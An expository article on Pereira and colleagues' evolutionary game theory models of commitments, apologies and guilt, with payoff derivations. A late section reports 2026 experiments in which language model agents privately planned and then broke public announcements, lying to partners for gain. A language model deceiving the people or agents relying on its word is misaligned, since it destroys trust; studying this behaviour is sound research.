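# Luís Moniz Pereira's models of commitment, apology and guilt in multi-agent cooperation

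## Pereira's question and the method behind the models

Luís Moniz Pereira is a Portuguese computer scientist who, with a small group of co-authors, has used evolutionary game theory to study how moral behaviour spreads among self-interested agents. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematics of populations in which successful behaviours become more common. Between 2013 and 2017 the group published models of agreements made before cooperation starts, apologies for breaking those agreements, and guilt at letting a partner down. Each model yields conditions, in terms of costs and benefits, under which the behaviour and cooperation spread together.

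Pereira came to the subject from logic. According to Academia Europaea's career profile, *Luís Moniz Pereira*, he was in Edinburgh University's Department of Computational Logic in 1974 and at Universidade Nova de Lisboa from 1978. He became professor emeritus there in 2021. He is "considered one of the founders of Logic Programming" (Universidade Nova de Lisboa, *Luis Moniz Pereira*, 2024), in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. He later applied those tools to machine ethics, the attempt to give artificial agents some capacity for moral judgment, and wrote *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016) with Ari Saptawijaya. In *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, Pereira (2021) divides this work into an individual realm, which uses logic programs to work out what one agent may permissibly do, and a collective realm, which examines whether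 cooperation emerges in a whole population.

Pereira developed all his models of collective behaviour with collaborators. The Anh Han wrote his doctoral thesis under Pereira, Francisco C. Santos guided its evolutionary part, and Tom Lenaerts was one of its examiners. In *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Han (2012) began with a problem from artificial intelligence, inferring an agent's intentions from its past actions, and then asked how that ability affects a large population. He argued that when intentions are too hard to read, an agent can bring them into the open by proposing a commitment. Luis Martinez-Vaquero, from the same Brussels laboratories as Lenaerts, joined for the later models. The main results are in three papers. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) modelled commitments in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*. Martinez-Vaquero,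 Han and colleagues (2015) added mistakes and their repair in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) turned to guilt in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*.

White (2020), in *Pereira book review*, takes the question behind these models from Pereira's later book on machine ethics: "Once certain rules are defined, how does the social game evolve?" More concretely, the question is which moral behaviours can spread if agents copy whoever earns the most. Han and Pereira, in *Evolutionary Machine Ethics*, identify the obstacle as the free-rider, an agent that benefits from a cooperative arrangement without contributing its share.

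This is a bottom-up way of doing ethics. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) contrast it with a top-down approach, in which the modeller fixes moral principles first and makes the agents obey them. They also distrust statistics about the solutions most people accept, because consensus is not a reliable sign of what is right. The same caution applies to their own method, since a behaviour can spread by imitation without being right. The models can show only whether a behaviour survives alongside its rivals. The emergence is also not wholly spontaneous. In *Emergence of Cooperation via Intention Recognition, Commitment, and Apology*, Han, Pereira and colleagues give some agents the relevant abilities from the start, and imitation then determines whether those agents prosper.

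### A promise or an emotion as a strategy

Such a model represents a promise or an emotion as a strategy, a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation and how much payoff it gives up by doing so. A promise becomes an offer, a fee for making it binding, a move that depends on the answer, and a payment if someone breaks the deal. Guilt becomes a loss that an agent inflicts on itself after defecting, and the agent may then change its behavior.

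The philosophical justification is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of. Han and Pereira trace the idea to Alan Turing's universal machine, which can run the same program on physically different hardware. If guilt is defined by its role in producing behaviour, a software agent can have the functional equivalent. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira, Han and colleagues conclude that guilt needs no human-like body to be useful in a population. The 2017 guilt paper treats emotions as strategies "sans specific embodiment nor subjective quale" (a quale is the felt quality of an experience).

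The mathematics in these models contains only moves and payoffs, so it does not imply that any agent feels anything. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept every calculation and dispute only the name "guilt".

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Donation game

All three models use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. In Han and Pereira's example, two prisoners get six years each if both stay silent and eight years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one gets two years and the other gets ten. Confessing saves a prisoner four years if the other stays silent and two if the other confesses, so both confess and serve two years more than if both had stayed silent.

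In general notation, T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

The Donation game is the simplest case. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The standard example in these papers has b = 2 and c = 1:

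| Payoff to the player in the row | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | R = 1 | S = −1 |
| Defects | T = 2 | P = 0 |

Here a player earns exactly c, one point, more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. If both defect, each gets nothing instead of the one point each would have earned had both cooperated.

The 2013 commitment model uses a single round. The apology and guilt models use the repeated, or iterated, game, in which the same two agents meet again and can respond to what happened before. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let each round lead to another with probability 0.9, which gives ten rounds on average; the main guilt calculations use exactly ten. The repeated game also requires that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. The payoffs above meet this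 condition, since 2 is greater than 1.

### From payoffs to a long-run population

All three papers run the same machinery on a population of N = 100 agents, each of which has one strategy.

Payoff serves as fitness. Suppose k agents use strategy A and the remaining N − k use B, and write π(A,B) for what an A player earns against a B player. The average payoff of an A player is then

f_A(k) = [(k − 1) · π(A,A) + (N − k) · π(A,B)] / (N − 1)

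where k − 1 appears because nobody plays against itself. The formula for B has the same form. One could read fitness biologically, with successful agents leaving more offspring, but the papers read it socially: successful agents attract imitators.

Imitation follows the Fermi rule. Draw two agents at random, with fitness f₁ and f₂. The first adopts the strategy of the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁)))

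The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect, and an agent copies the other's strategy with a 50% chance. If the other agent earns one point more, the chance is 52.5% at β = 0.1 and about 73% at β = 1. Agents therefore sometimes copy a worse strategy, and a poor strategy can spread to some extent by chance.

The commitment and apology papers set β at 0.1, and the guilt paper sets it at 1. The apology and guilt papers both use repeated games, and their difference in β matters less than it seems to. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues apply the rule to the total payoff from about ten rounds, while Pereira and colleagues, in the guilt paper, apply it to the average payoff per round. A steady lead of one point per round therefore has about the same effect in both.

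If agents only imitate each other, all 100 eventually share one strategy and have no other to copy. The models therefore add mutation, in which an agent very rarely switches at random to another strategy on the list. Because mutations are so rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next mutation.

The chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over is its fixation probability. At each step the number of A players may rise by one, because a B player copies an A player, or fall by one, because the copying goes the other way. Call the two probabilities T⁺ and T⁻ (no relation to the payoff T). For one A mutant among 99 B players, the fixation probability is

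ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ ∏ⱼ T⁻(j)/T⁺(j)), with i running from 1 to N − 1 and j from 1 to i

Under the Fermi rule, each ratio T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) equals e^(−β(f_A(j) − f_B(j))). The ratios multiply, so a mutant with a slight disadvantage at every step has a very small chance of taking over the population. If β is 0, every ratio is 1 and ρ is 1/N, or 1/100 in a population of 100. Selection favors a mutant whose fixation probability is higher than this neutral benchmark.

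The last step ignores the short periods when two strategies compete and considers only the uniform populations between them. With q strategies, there are q such states. From the all-B state, the next mutant is an A player with probability 1/(q − 1), and it takes over with probability ρ, so the population moves to all-A with probability ρ/(q − 1). These moves form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Over a long run, the chain spends a fixed share of its time in each state, wherever it starts, and those shares are the stationary distribution. In matrix terms, this is the normalised eigenvector, for eigenvalue 1, of the transposed transition matrix. A figure of 70% for a strategy thus means that the whole population uses it 70% of the time, not that 70 of the 100 agents are using it at any given moment.

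### Why plain cooperation fails

There is a short cut for comparing two strategies. Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if one A player is likelier to take over a population of B than the reverse. In a large population, and for any strength of selection, this holds when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

The weights are equal because a takeover passes through every possible mixture, from one A player to all but one. Averaged over these mixtures, an agent meets A and B players equally often, so the test is which strategy earns more in a half-and-half population.

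Now let A be plain cooperation and B plain defection. The left side is R + S = 1 − 1 = 0 and the right side is T + P = 2 + 0 = 2, so cooperation fails the test. A larger benefit would not change this, because in terms of b and c the condition is b − 2c > b, which is false for any positive c.

With k cooperators among 100 agents, a cooperator earns (2k − 101)/99 on average and a defector earns 2k/99. The cooperator is therefore behind by 101/99, or about 1.02 points, at every value of k. At β = 0.1, selection is weak and a one-point lead only slightly affects each decision. Even so, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.097, nearly ten times the neutral benchmark, while a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.000004. If these were the only two strategies, the population would consist entirely of defectors more than 99.99%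 of the time.

Cooperation therefore needs help, and the best-known kind is repetition. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 10 points each. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat loses 1 point in the first round and nothing after that, while the defector gains 2. The test now gives 10 − 1 = 9 against 2 + 0 = 2, so tit-for-tat is risk-dominant. But this calculation leaves out mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that in the repeated game without commitments, tit-for-tat gives way to permanent defection as mistakes become more common.

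### What the method assumes

In the basic models, any agent can meet any other. There are no neighbourhoods or families, and agents do not choose partners by reputation. Han and colleagues deliberately left these out of the 2013 model, along with repeated interaction, so any cooperation that appears must come from the commitments. Real groups, however, usually have several of these supports for cooperation at once.

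The list of strategies is short and fixed. The commitment and guilt models start with five strategies each, and the apology model has up to 20 before apology is added. Agents copy whole strategies and never combine parts of two or invent new ones, a limit that Han and colleagues acknowledge in their research summary. A strategy therefore "wins" only against the others on the list, and adding one well-chosen rival could overturn the result. The 2013 paper partly guards against this. For instance, it leaves out agents that propose a deal and then defect only after checking that at least one listed strategy dominates them.

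Assuming that mutation is rare makes the calculation tractable, because at most two strategies ever compete at once, but it also rules out lasting mixtures of strategies. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues say they set mixed equilibria aside because of their complexity. Yet Han and Pereira give hunters and prey as an example of strategies that keep each other in balance. Such a population cannot appear in the chain, because each of the chain's states is a population in which everyone uses the same strategy.

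## Commitment: agreeing in advance and paying for a breach

In the 2013 paper, a commitment is an agreement to cooperate that two players make before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One player proposes the deal and pays an arrangement cost, ε, to make it credible. If the other player accepts and then defects, it owes the proposer compensation, δ. If the other player refuses, they do not play and both earn nothing. Han and colleagues give marriage as the classic example, because a mutual bond gives the relationship some stability and reduces the fear of exploitation.

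Pereira and his coauthors compare commitment with costly punishment, in which a player pays to reduce a defector's payoff. Defectors can be punished even if they never agreed to cooperate, and their victims receive no compensation. With a commitment, players may refuse the terms, and only those who accept can owe compensation, which goes to the partner who kept the deal.

### Five strategies

A proposer, called COMP, offers the deal to everyone it meets and cooperates if the other player accepts. The plain cooperator, C, accepts any deal because it would cooperate anyway. The plain defector, D, refuses every deal because accepting would oblige it to pay compensation. The other two strategies free-ride on the proposer's effort. FAKE accepts the deal and then defects. FREE accepts and cooperates, but it never offers a deal, and it defects when there is none.

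The table gives the payoffs from meeting a proposer in the Donation game, with b = 2 and c = 1. It uses ε = 0.25 and δ = 4, as Han and colleagues do to illustrate the model.

| Proposer's partner | Partner earns | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|
| COMP | b − c − ε/2 = 0.875 | b − c − ε/2 = 0.875 |
| C | b − c = 1 | b − c − ε = 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| FAKE | b − δ = −2 | −c + δ − ε = 2.75 |
| FREE | b − c = 1 | b − c − ε = 0.75 |

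Two proposers need only one deal, so each pays ε half the time. When neither player is a proposer, D, FAKE and FREE all defect.

### When proposers prevail

The risk-dominance test, which compares earnings in a half-and-half population, gives one inequality for each of the three defecting strategies:

- Against D: (b − c − ε/2) + 0 > 0 + 0, so ε < 2(b − c).
- Against FREE: (b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0, so ε < 2(b − c)/3.
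- Against FAKE: (b − c − ε/2) + (−c + δ − ε) > (b − δ) + 0, so δ > c + 3ε/4.

FREE limits the arrangement cost, ε, more strictly than D does, so it sets the maximum. With b = 2 and c = 1, ε must stay below 0.667. The minimum compensation depends on FAKE. With the same b and c, and ε = 0.25, the compensation must exceed 1.1875.

Compensation does nothing against FREE players, who never break a deal. This explains why, as Han and colleagues emphasise, raising δ further once it is past its threshold hardly increases cooperation, whereas raising ε can destroy it. As ε nears its limit, FREE players become more common, followed by D players. Beyond the limit, these two strategies dominate. A larger b − c makes the game more valuable and can justify a higher ε. Pereira and colleagues write in their 2021 summary that penalties should be high "but without being too high", yet the 2013 inequalities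 contain no upper limit on δ.

Neither limit protects proposers (COMP) from plain cooperators (C), who accept every deal but never pay to arrange one. In a population of only these two strategies, C therefore earns 1, while COMP earns between 0.75 and 0.875. COMP scores 1.625 on the risk-dominance test against 2 for C, and it fails the test for any arrangement cost ε above zero. A single cooperator takes over a population of proposers with probability 0.020, twice the neutral benchmark.

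The population therefore moves in a cycle. Once everyone is a plain cooperator, nobody proposes deals, and D, FAKE or FREE soon takes over. Proposers can then return. A lone proposer among defectors declines to play, earns zero as they do, and starts to gain once a second proposer appears. The probability that a single proposer takes over a population of D players is 0.023. In the long run, with the payoffs in the table, the population consists of proposers about 68% of the time, D players 14%, FREE players 11%, cooperators 5% and FAKE players 3%. Without commitments, it consisted of defectors almost all the time.

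### Sharing the arrangement cost

FREE does well because the proposer pays the whole cost. Han and colleagues therefore add a proposer, COMS, who asks the partner to pay half and declines to play if the partner refuses. They also add versions of C, FAKE and FREE that agree to share the cost. The original versions refuse, so they earn nothing from COMS.

A FREE player that shares the cost earns b − c − ε/2 from COMS, the same as two COMS players earn from each other. FREE therefore loses its advantage, and the limit on the arrangement cost rises to ε < 2(b − c), three times the old limit. A FAKE player that shares has paid half the cost before it cheats, which lowers the required compensation to δ > c + ε/4. In the running example, the arrangement cost must now be below 2 and the compensation above 1.0625. Han and colleagues describe the change as "generosity is traded for stability". When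 deals cost almost nothing to arrange, the generous COMP does slightly better, because it does not put off partners who dislike sharing.

The wider limit marks where the strategy can survive, which is a poor guide to how much its players earn. Two COMS players each earn b − c − ε/2, which is 0.25 at ε = 1.5, so the strategy can still beat its defecting rivals even when arranging the deal uses up three quarters of the gain from cooperation.

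### Commitment compared with punishment

Both mechanisms involve a cost to the enforcer and a loss to the offender, so Han and colleagues could compare them at equal cost. At ε ≈ 0.05, punishment had to reduce each defector's payoff by about 14, seven times the most a player can gain in a single round, to produce as much cooperation as commitments did. For commitments at the same ε, the threshold for δ is only 1.0375.

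Much of the difference probably comes from the right to refuse an interaction. A lone punisher among defectors loses c by cooperating with each of them and then loses more by punishing them, whereas a lone proposer loses nothing. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of compensation and partner choice, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

Punishment does better than commitment when ε and δ are both large. FREE players do well under the commitment system when deals are costly, whereas punishers penalise them for defecting. Sharing the cost of the deal removes much of this disadvantage. Han and colleagues also point out that punishers can punish cooperators, which people have been seen to do in experiments and which can undermine cooperation. Commitments avoid this because nobody can penalise a player who made no promise.

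### Enforcing the compensation

The scheme depends on cheats paying compensation, but a FAKE player will not hand over δ willingly, and the 2013 model has no court or police to force it. Han and colleagues argue that enforcement need not be perfect. If the proposer collects compensation with probability p, it receives pδ per breach on average, which must exceed the same threshold as before. For p = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the condition is 0.5δ > 1.1875, so δ must exceed 2.375. With δ fixed at 4, proposers remain risk-dominant over FAKE as long as they collect in at least 30% of breaches.

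The reply works for moderately unreliable enforcement, but it weakens as p falls because the required compensation grows in proportion to 1/p. At p = 0.1 it is almost 12, which a cheat may be unable to pay. Enforcement also costs money, and if proposers bear that cost, it counts towards ε, which has the tighter limit. Somebody must also establish who defected. At δ = 4, a proposer earns 2.75 from a cheat but only 0.75 from an honest C or FREE player, so it would profit from a false accusation, a possibility the model leaves out.

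*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) presents a later model without compensation. Two players can make a non-binding promise, at a cost to each, and then choose whether to cooperate, defect or leave. Leaving gives a higher payoff than mutual defection and a lower one than mutual cooperation. The exit option made players somewhat more willing to promise, but cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as promising had any cost, and most players left instead. Cooperation recovered only when an institution rewarded those who promised and then cooperated; in the main example, the reward had to be about 0.75 per player. If the institution rewarded anyone who promised and did not defect, some players promised, left and collected the reward.

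### Free-riders who help proposers

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 1,000 agents and allowed strategies to coexist, which the 2013 calculation rules out. Proposers formed a stable mixture with FREE players, whom they call acceptors. Each type does well when rare, because a lone acceptor among proposers gets agreements without giving up any payoff to arrange them, and a lone proposer among acceptors is the only agent who can start cooperation.

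Whether acceptors are useful depends on when the proposer pays. In one version of the single-round game, the proposer pays ε only after the partner has agreed, as in the 2013 model. Proposers then make up a fraction 1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2) of the mixture, or 86% with b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.25. Acceptors are only a burden in this version: when Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed them, proposers made up the whole population and cooperation rose slightly.

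In the other version, the proposer pays ε before it knows whether the other player will accept, so it loses ε whenever it meets a defector. Proposers make up a smaller share of the mixture, 1 − ε/(b − c), or 75% in the example. But when Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the acceptors, plain defectors took over.

Acceptors make it possible for proposers to spread among defectors. An acceptor also defects when it meets a defector and earns the same zero, so acceptors can become more common by chance. If a fraction y of the population are acceptors and the rest are defectors, a newly arrived proposer gains b − c from each acceptor and pays ε in every encounter, for an average of y(b − c) − ε. This is positive once y exceeds ε/(b − c), or 25% in the example. Without acceptors, the first proposers find no partners and lose ε on every offer.

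The mixtures disappear in repeated games. The proposer pays once for a relationship of many rounds, so the initial payment matters much less, and acceptors generally reduce cooperation by helping defectors succeed. Acceptors take over when a deal costs so much that proposers cannot compete with partners who pay nothing. They also take over when players can make mistakes and apologise for them, if apologies cost too little. In that case, acceptors who defect in every round and apologise each time replace everyone else.

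### Pledges by AI developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers as the 2013 paper, applies the idea to companies racing to develop AI. In its model, teams that skip safety precautions work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If the risk is low enough (below one in three when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast), skipping precautions gives the highest total payoff, and punishing every unsafe team suppresses useful innovation. At intermediate risk, safety would be better for the group, but unsafe teams outcompete safe ones. The proposed remedy lets pairs of teams pledge to be safe and penalises only those who break a pledge. Either the partner or an institution slows the offender down. This reduced unsafe behaviour at intermediate risk without reducing it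 at low risk, although weak penalties allowed some teams to pledge and cheat. The welfare calculation covers only the racing teams, so the range of risks in which unsafe development looks beneficial would shrink if a disaster also harmed the public.

### Promises between language models

Experiments published in 2026 gave language models the role of the agents in the commitment model, usually with no penalty for breaking a promise. Economists call such costless, non-binding messages cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games. In half the matches, each model sent the other a one-sentence message before every move. Messages cut the rate at which models changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%, and raised the rate of joint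 cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

That is a large effect for messages without consequences, but the messages may not work as promises. Two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, had switched actions almost every round when they could not communicate, which accounts for much of the average drop. When Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text, it steadied Falcon's play about as much as the real message did, but steadied Qwen's play less. The effect reversed in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. The main measure records whether a model repeats its last action, so a model that defects steadily scores as well as one that keeps its word.

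In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured promise-breaking directly in nine larger models. They assigned each model an announced action in a single-round game, then let it choose its actual action in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, usually to their own benefit. Because the researchers wrote the announcements, this is weak evidence about whether a model keeps promises it makes itself.

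The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed that weakness. It had groups of five agents plan privately, announce an action publicly and then act, over ten rounds of six games. The breach rate depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never breached in a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, but did so 61.9% of the time when one player had to volunteer to accept a loss for the group. Llama 4 Maverick's breach rate reached 98.6% in a game about visiting a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half the players go. Where breaches were most common, agents had already described more than 90% of them in their private plans. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say, and told it to maximise its outcome.

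In mixed groups, only some players treated an announcement as binding. In a game where diners split the bill equally, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the Claude agents announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted from the first round through the tenth. It was much smaller in the other games, where trusting an announcement transfers money less directly. Groups mixing GPT-5.2 and Claude had stopped lying by the fourth round, but they still did not cooperate, and announced that they would order the expensive meal.

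Binding agreements worked far better. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let six models draft contracts that attached payments to particular actions, vote on the drafts, and play under the winning contract if they accepted it. On a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation, average payoffs across four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, rose from 0.07 without a mechanism to 0.80 with contracts. Repeating the game with the same partner gave 0.59. The older GPT-4o scored only 0.45 under contracts, so agents must also be able to recognise a good deal. The payments passed in full from one player to another, and the experiment always enforced them. In the 2013 model's terms, ε was 0 and p was 1, the most favourable conditions a commitment can have.

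## Apology and forgiveness: repairing an agreement after a mistake

A single mistake can end a commitment that covers many rounds. Suppose two honest players agree to cooperate for as long as their game lasts, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. In each round, noise makes each player do the opposite of what it intends with probability α. If any defection ends the agreement, the agreement survives a round with probability (1 − α)² and lasts 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − α)²) rounds on average. This average is 8.5 of the expected ten rounds at α = 0.01, but only 3.7 at α = 0.1, where about 70% of agreements between honest players break before the game is over.

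In their 2013 conference paper *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues let a player who defects keep the agreement going by paying the partner. Their strategy COMA proposes a commitment, cooperates, and apologises for its mistakes. With b = 2, c = 1, noise of 0.05, an arrangement cost of 1, compensation of 2.5 and an apology payment of 2, the population used COMA 75% of the time.

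They then removed the commitment, so that a player who failed to apologise owed nothing. The apologising strategy's share fell to 23%, while a strategy that defected and never apologised reached 48%. Without a commitment, apology could beat such defectors only if the benefit of cooperation was more than six times its cost. The best payment was also much higher with a commitment than without one, which Han and colleagues sum up as "commitments bring about sincerity".

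### The 2015 model

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues widened the choice of strategies. In their model, a strategy specifies whether the player proposes agreements, only accepts them, or refuses them. It also specifies whether the player cooperates or defects inside an agreement, and what it does outside one: always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or play the reverse of tit-for-tat. Proposers and acceptors each have eight combinations and refusers have four, which makes 20 strategies. When the model later adds apology, a strategy also specifies whether the player pays after defecting.

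The standard settings match the single-round example (b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4), with noise of 0.01 or 0.1. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also varied whether the players carry on playing or stop and earn nothing after a refusal and after a breach.

### Revenge

Without apology, the most successful strategy proposes a deal, cooperates while it lasts, and defects for good once it breaks. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. This strategy does best when a breach doesn't end the game. At a noise level of 0.1, honest proposers of all types had a combined share of 50% when play always continued, and plain defectors had 11%. When a breach ended the game, honest proposers had 18% and plain defectors had 26%.

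Staying to defect gives a higher payoff than leaving because a player who leaves gets zero, while one who stays gets b whenever the partner cooperates, even by accident. "Revenge" is a strong word for this strategy, since it defects after any breach, including one it caused itself. Unlike costly punishment, defecting also saves the player the cost c.

The rounds of cooperation before a breach make up for the permanent defection after it. Two revenge players cooperate in about 84% of their moves at noise of 0.01 and 40% at noise of 0.1, while two permanent defectors cooperate only by mistake, in 1% and 10% of their moves. The strategy also limits what a cheat can gain, since the cheat loses δ after the first defection and then faces a partner who no longer cooperates. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues report cooperation of about 0.6 across the whole population when play always continues. This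 is the highest level in their four versions, and higher than in the same game without commitments.

Still, honest players lose a lot to accidents. At a noise level of 0.1, two revenge players each earn about 4 points over ten rounds, before the arrangement cost. They would have earned 9 each if the agreement had survived every mistake.

### What an apology does

In this model, a player who has defected apologises by paying its partner an amount a (written γ by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues). Forgiveness means accepting the payment and continuing the agreement, and in the main version the partner always accepts. A defector owes the compensation δ only if it does not apologise, as Lenaerts, Han and colleagues make clear in *When Apology Is Sincere, Cooperation Evolves, Even When Mistakes Occur Frequently*.

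In the model, an apology replaces the fine. A player who breaks an agreement can either pay a as an apology and keep the agreement, or pay the fine δ and lose it. The psychologist Michael McCullough, discussing the model in *Thinking Outside the Box*, instead treats the apology as an extra sum on top of the fine. In his example, two children agree to take turns cleaning a cat's litter box, and a child who misses a turn owes the other a fifty-cent fine.

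The danger is a cheat who defects on purpose and apologises every time. In each round the cheat receives b and pays a, while its honest partner pays c and receives a. With b = 2 and c = 1 and no noise, their earnings per round are:

| Apology payment | Cheat earns b − a | Honest partner earns a − c |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating costs c and defecting with an apology costs a, so a player who cheats and apologises does better than an honest one only when a is less than c. Two honest players earn 1 each. When a = 0.5, the cheat earns more than 1 and its partner loses on every round, yet the agreement never breaks. When a = 2, the cheat earns nothing and its partner earns 1, as it would with an honest player.

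### The lower limit

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues use the risk-dominance test to derive the exact conditions for a single round without noise, in which everyone who defects apologises.

A fake proposer offers a deal and then defects. Two honest proposers earn b − c − ε/2 each. When an honest proposer meets a fake one, the honest player earns a − c − ε/2 and the fake one earns b − a − ε/2. Two fake proposers earn −ε/2 each, since both defect and their payments cancel. The honest proposer passes the test if

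(b − c − ε/2) + (a − c − ε/2) > (b − a − ε/2) − ε/2

which simplifies to a > c. The Methods section of the paper misprints one of these payoffs. It gives the fake proposer b plus the payment when it meets an honest one, although the fake proposer is the one who pays. With the plus sign, the condition would become −2c > 0, which is never true.

A fake acceptor also defects and apologises, but it leaves the whole arrangement cost to the proposer. It earns b − a from an honest proposer, who earns a − c − ε. Two fake acceptors never make a deal and earn nothing. The condition is now

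(b − c − ε/2) + (a − c − ε) > (b − a) + 0

or a > c + 3ε/4. With ε = 0.25 the payment must exceed 1.1875, the same figure as the minimum compensation in the single-round commitment model, where the fake player faced the same sums.

Longer games bring this limit down towards c because the proposer pays ε only once. In the general formula that Han and colleagues derived for the conference paper, the payment must exceed c + 3ε(1 − ω)/(4(1 − 2α)), where ω is the chance of another round. With ω = 0.9, the limit is about 1.02 at either level of noise. This fits the 2015 results, in which apologising proposers become the most common strategy once a reaches c.

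When apologies fall below the limit, fake proposers and fake acceptors take over, and Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found less cooperation than revenge alone produces. A revenge player stops cooperating with a cheat, but a player who accepts these apologies keeps cooperating until the game ends. When players forgave without payment, forgivers did better than the unforgiving only if b was at least about three times c.

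### The upper limit

A player can also pay too much when it apologises. Revenge players accept apologies but never make them. An apologiser paired with one pays *a* for each of its own mistakes but receives δ only once, when the partner's first mistake ends the agreement. If *a* is larger than δ, the apologiser loses on these exchanges.

Apologising can still succeed when a exceeds δ, because two apologisers keep their agreement for the whole game. At noise of 0.1, with play continuing after a breach, apologising risk-dominates the other strategy as long as a is below δ + 4.8, or 8.8 in the standard setting. With all the other strategies included, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found that apologisers stayed dominant until a reached about 7, well above δ = 4, after which revenge took over again.

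They nevertheless recommend a payment between c and δ, the range in which apologisers are most common. In later summaries, Lenaerts and colleagues say the payment should be far below the compensation, while *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) warns only against payments far above it. The calculations fit the second, looser wording better.

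In another version, each player had its own apology payment and minimum for forgiving others. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly, because they rejected apologies from others with the same strategy and their agreements broke after the first mistake. Successful payments fell in about the same range as before. Apology mattered more when mistakes were common and less when b was only slightly larger than c.

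Repair also did better than exclusion in a related game with larger groups. In *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues studied groups that shared a common pot and could expel defectors at a cost. Cooperators preferred not to expel anyone, or to do so only briefly, unless expulsion cost very little and no compensation was involved.

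### Sincerity in the model and in people

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology "sincere" if the payment that comes with it is large enough. The word doesn't imply regret, which the group studied only later, in its work on guilt. A deliberate cheat who pays 2 therefore makes the same apology as an honest player who pays 2 after a mistake. High payments make cheating unprofitable, so most remaining apologies come from honest players.

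Experiments on people have tested the related idea that a cost makes an apology more believable. In *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) begin with a model in which the offender knows whether the offence was accidental and the victim does not. An exploiter will leave rather than pay more than it gained from one offence, whereas an offender who values the relationship will pay up to what future cooperation is worth. The victim can therefore infer from a payment between these two amounts that the offender values the relationship. If one exploitation is worth 2 and each future round of cooperation is worth 1, with nine more rounds expected, the payment must lie between 2 and 9. The lower limit is higher than in the 2015 model because the cheat in that model competes with honest cooperators and loses to them as soon as apologising costs more than cooperating.

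In the first experiment, participants imagined an offender who apologised with or without a gift. In the second, the offender went to some trouble to apologise, for instance by cancelling a shift at work. In the third, a fictitious partner kept 800 of 1,000 yen and then sent an apology, either free or for a fee. Participants in all three experiments judged the apology more sincere when it involved a gift, trouble or a fee. In the third, they also refrained from sending a complaint when the partner had paid the fee.

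Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite this work to support their result, but it supports a different mechanism. In the last two experiments, what the offender gave up did not go to the victim, so the apology worked by changing what the victim believed. Players in the 2015 model form no beliefs about each other, and the payment works by moving money from the offender to the victim.

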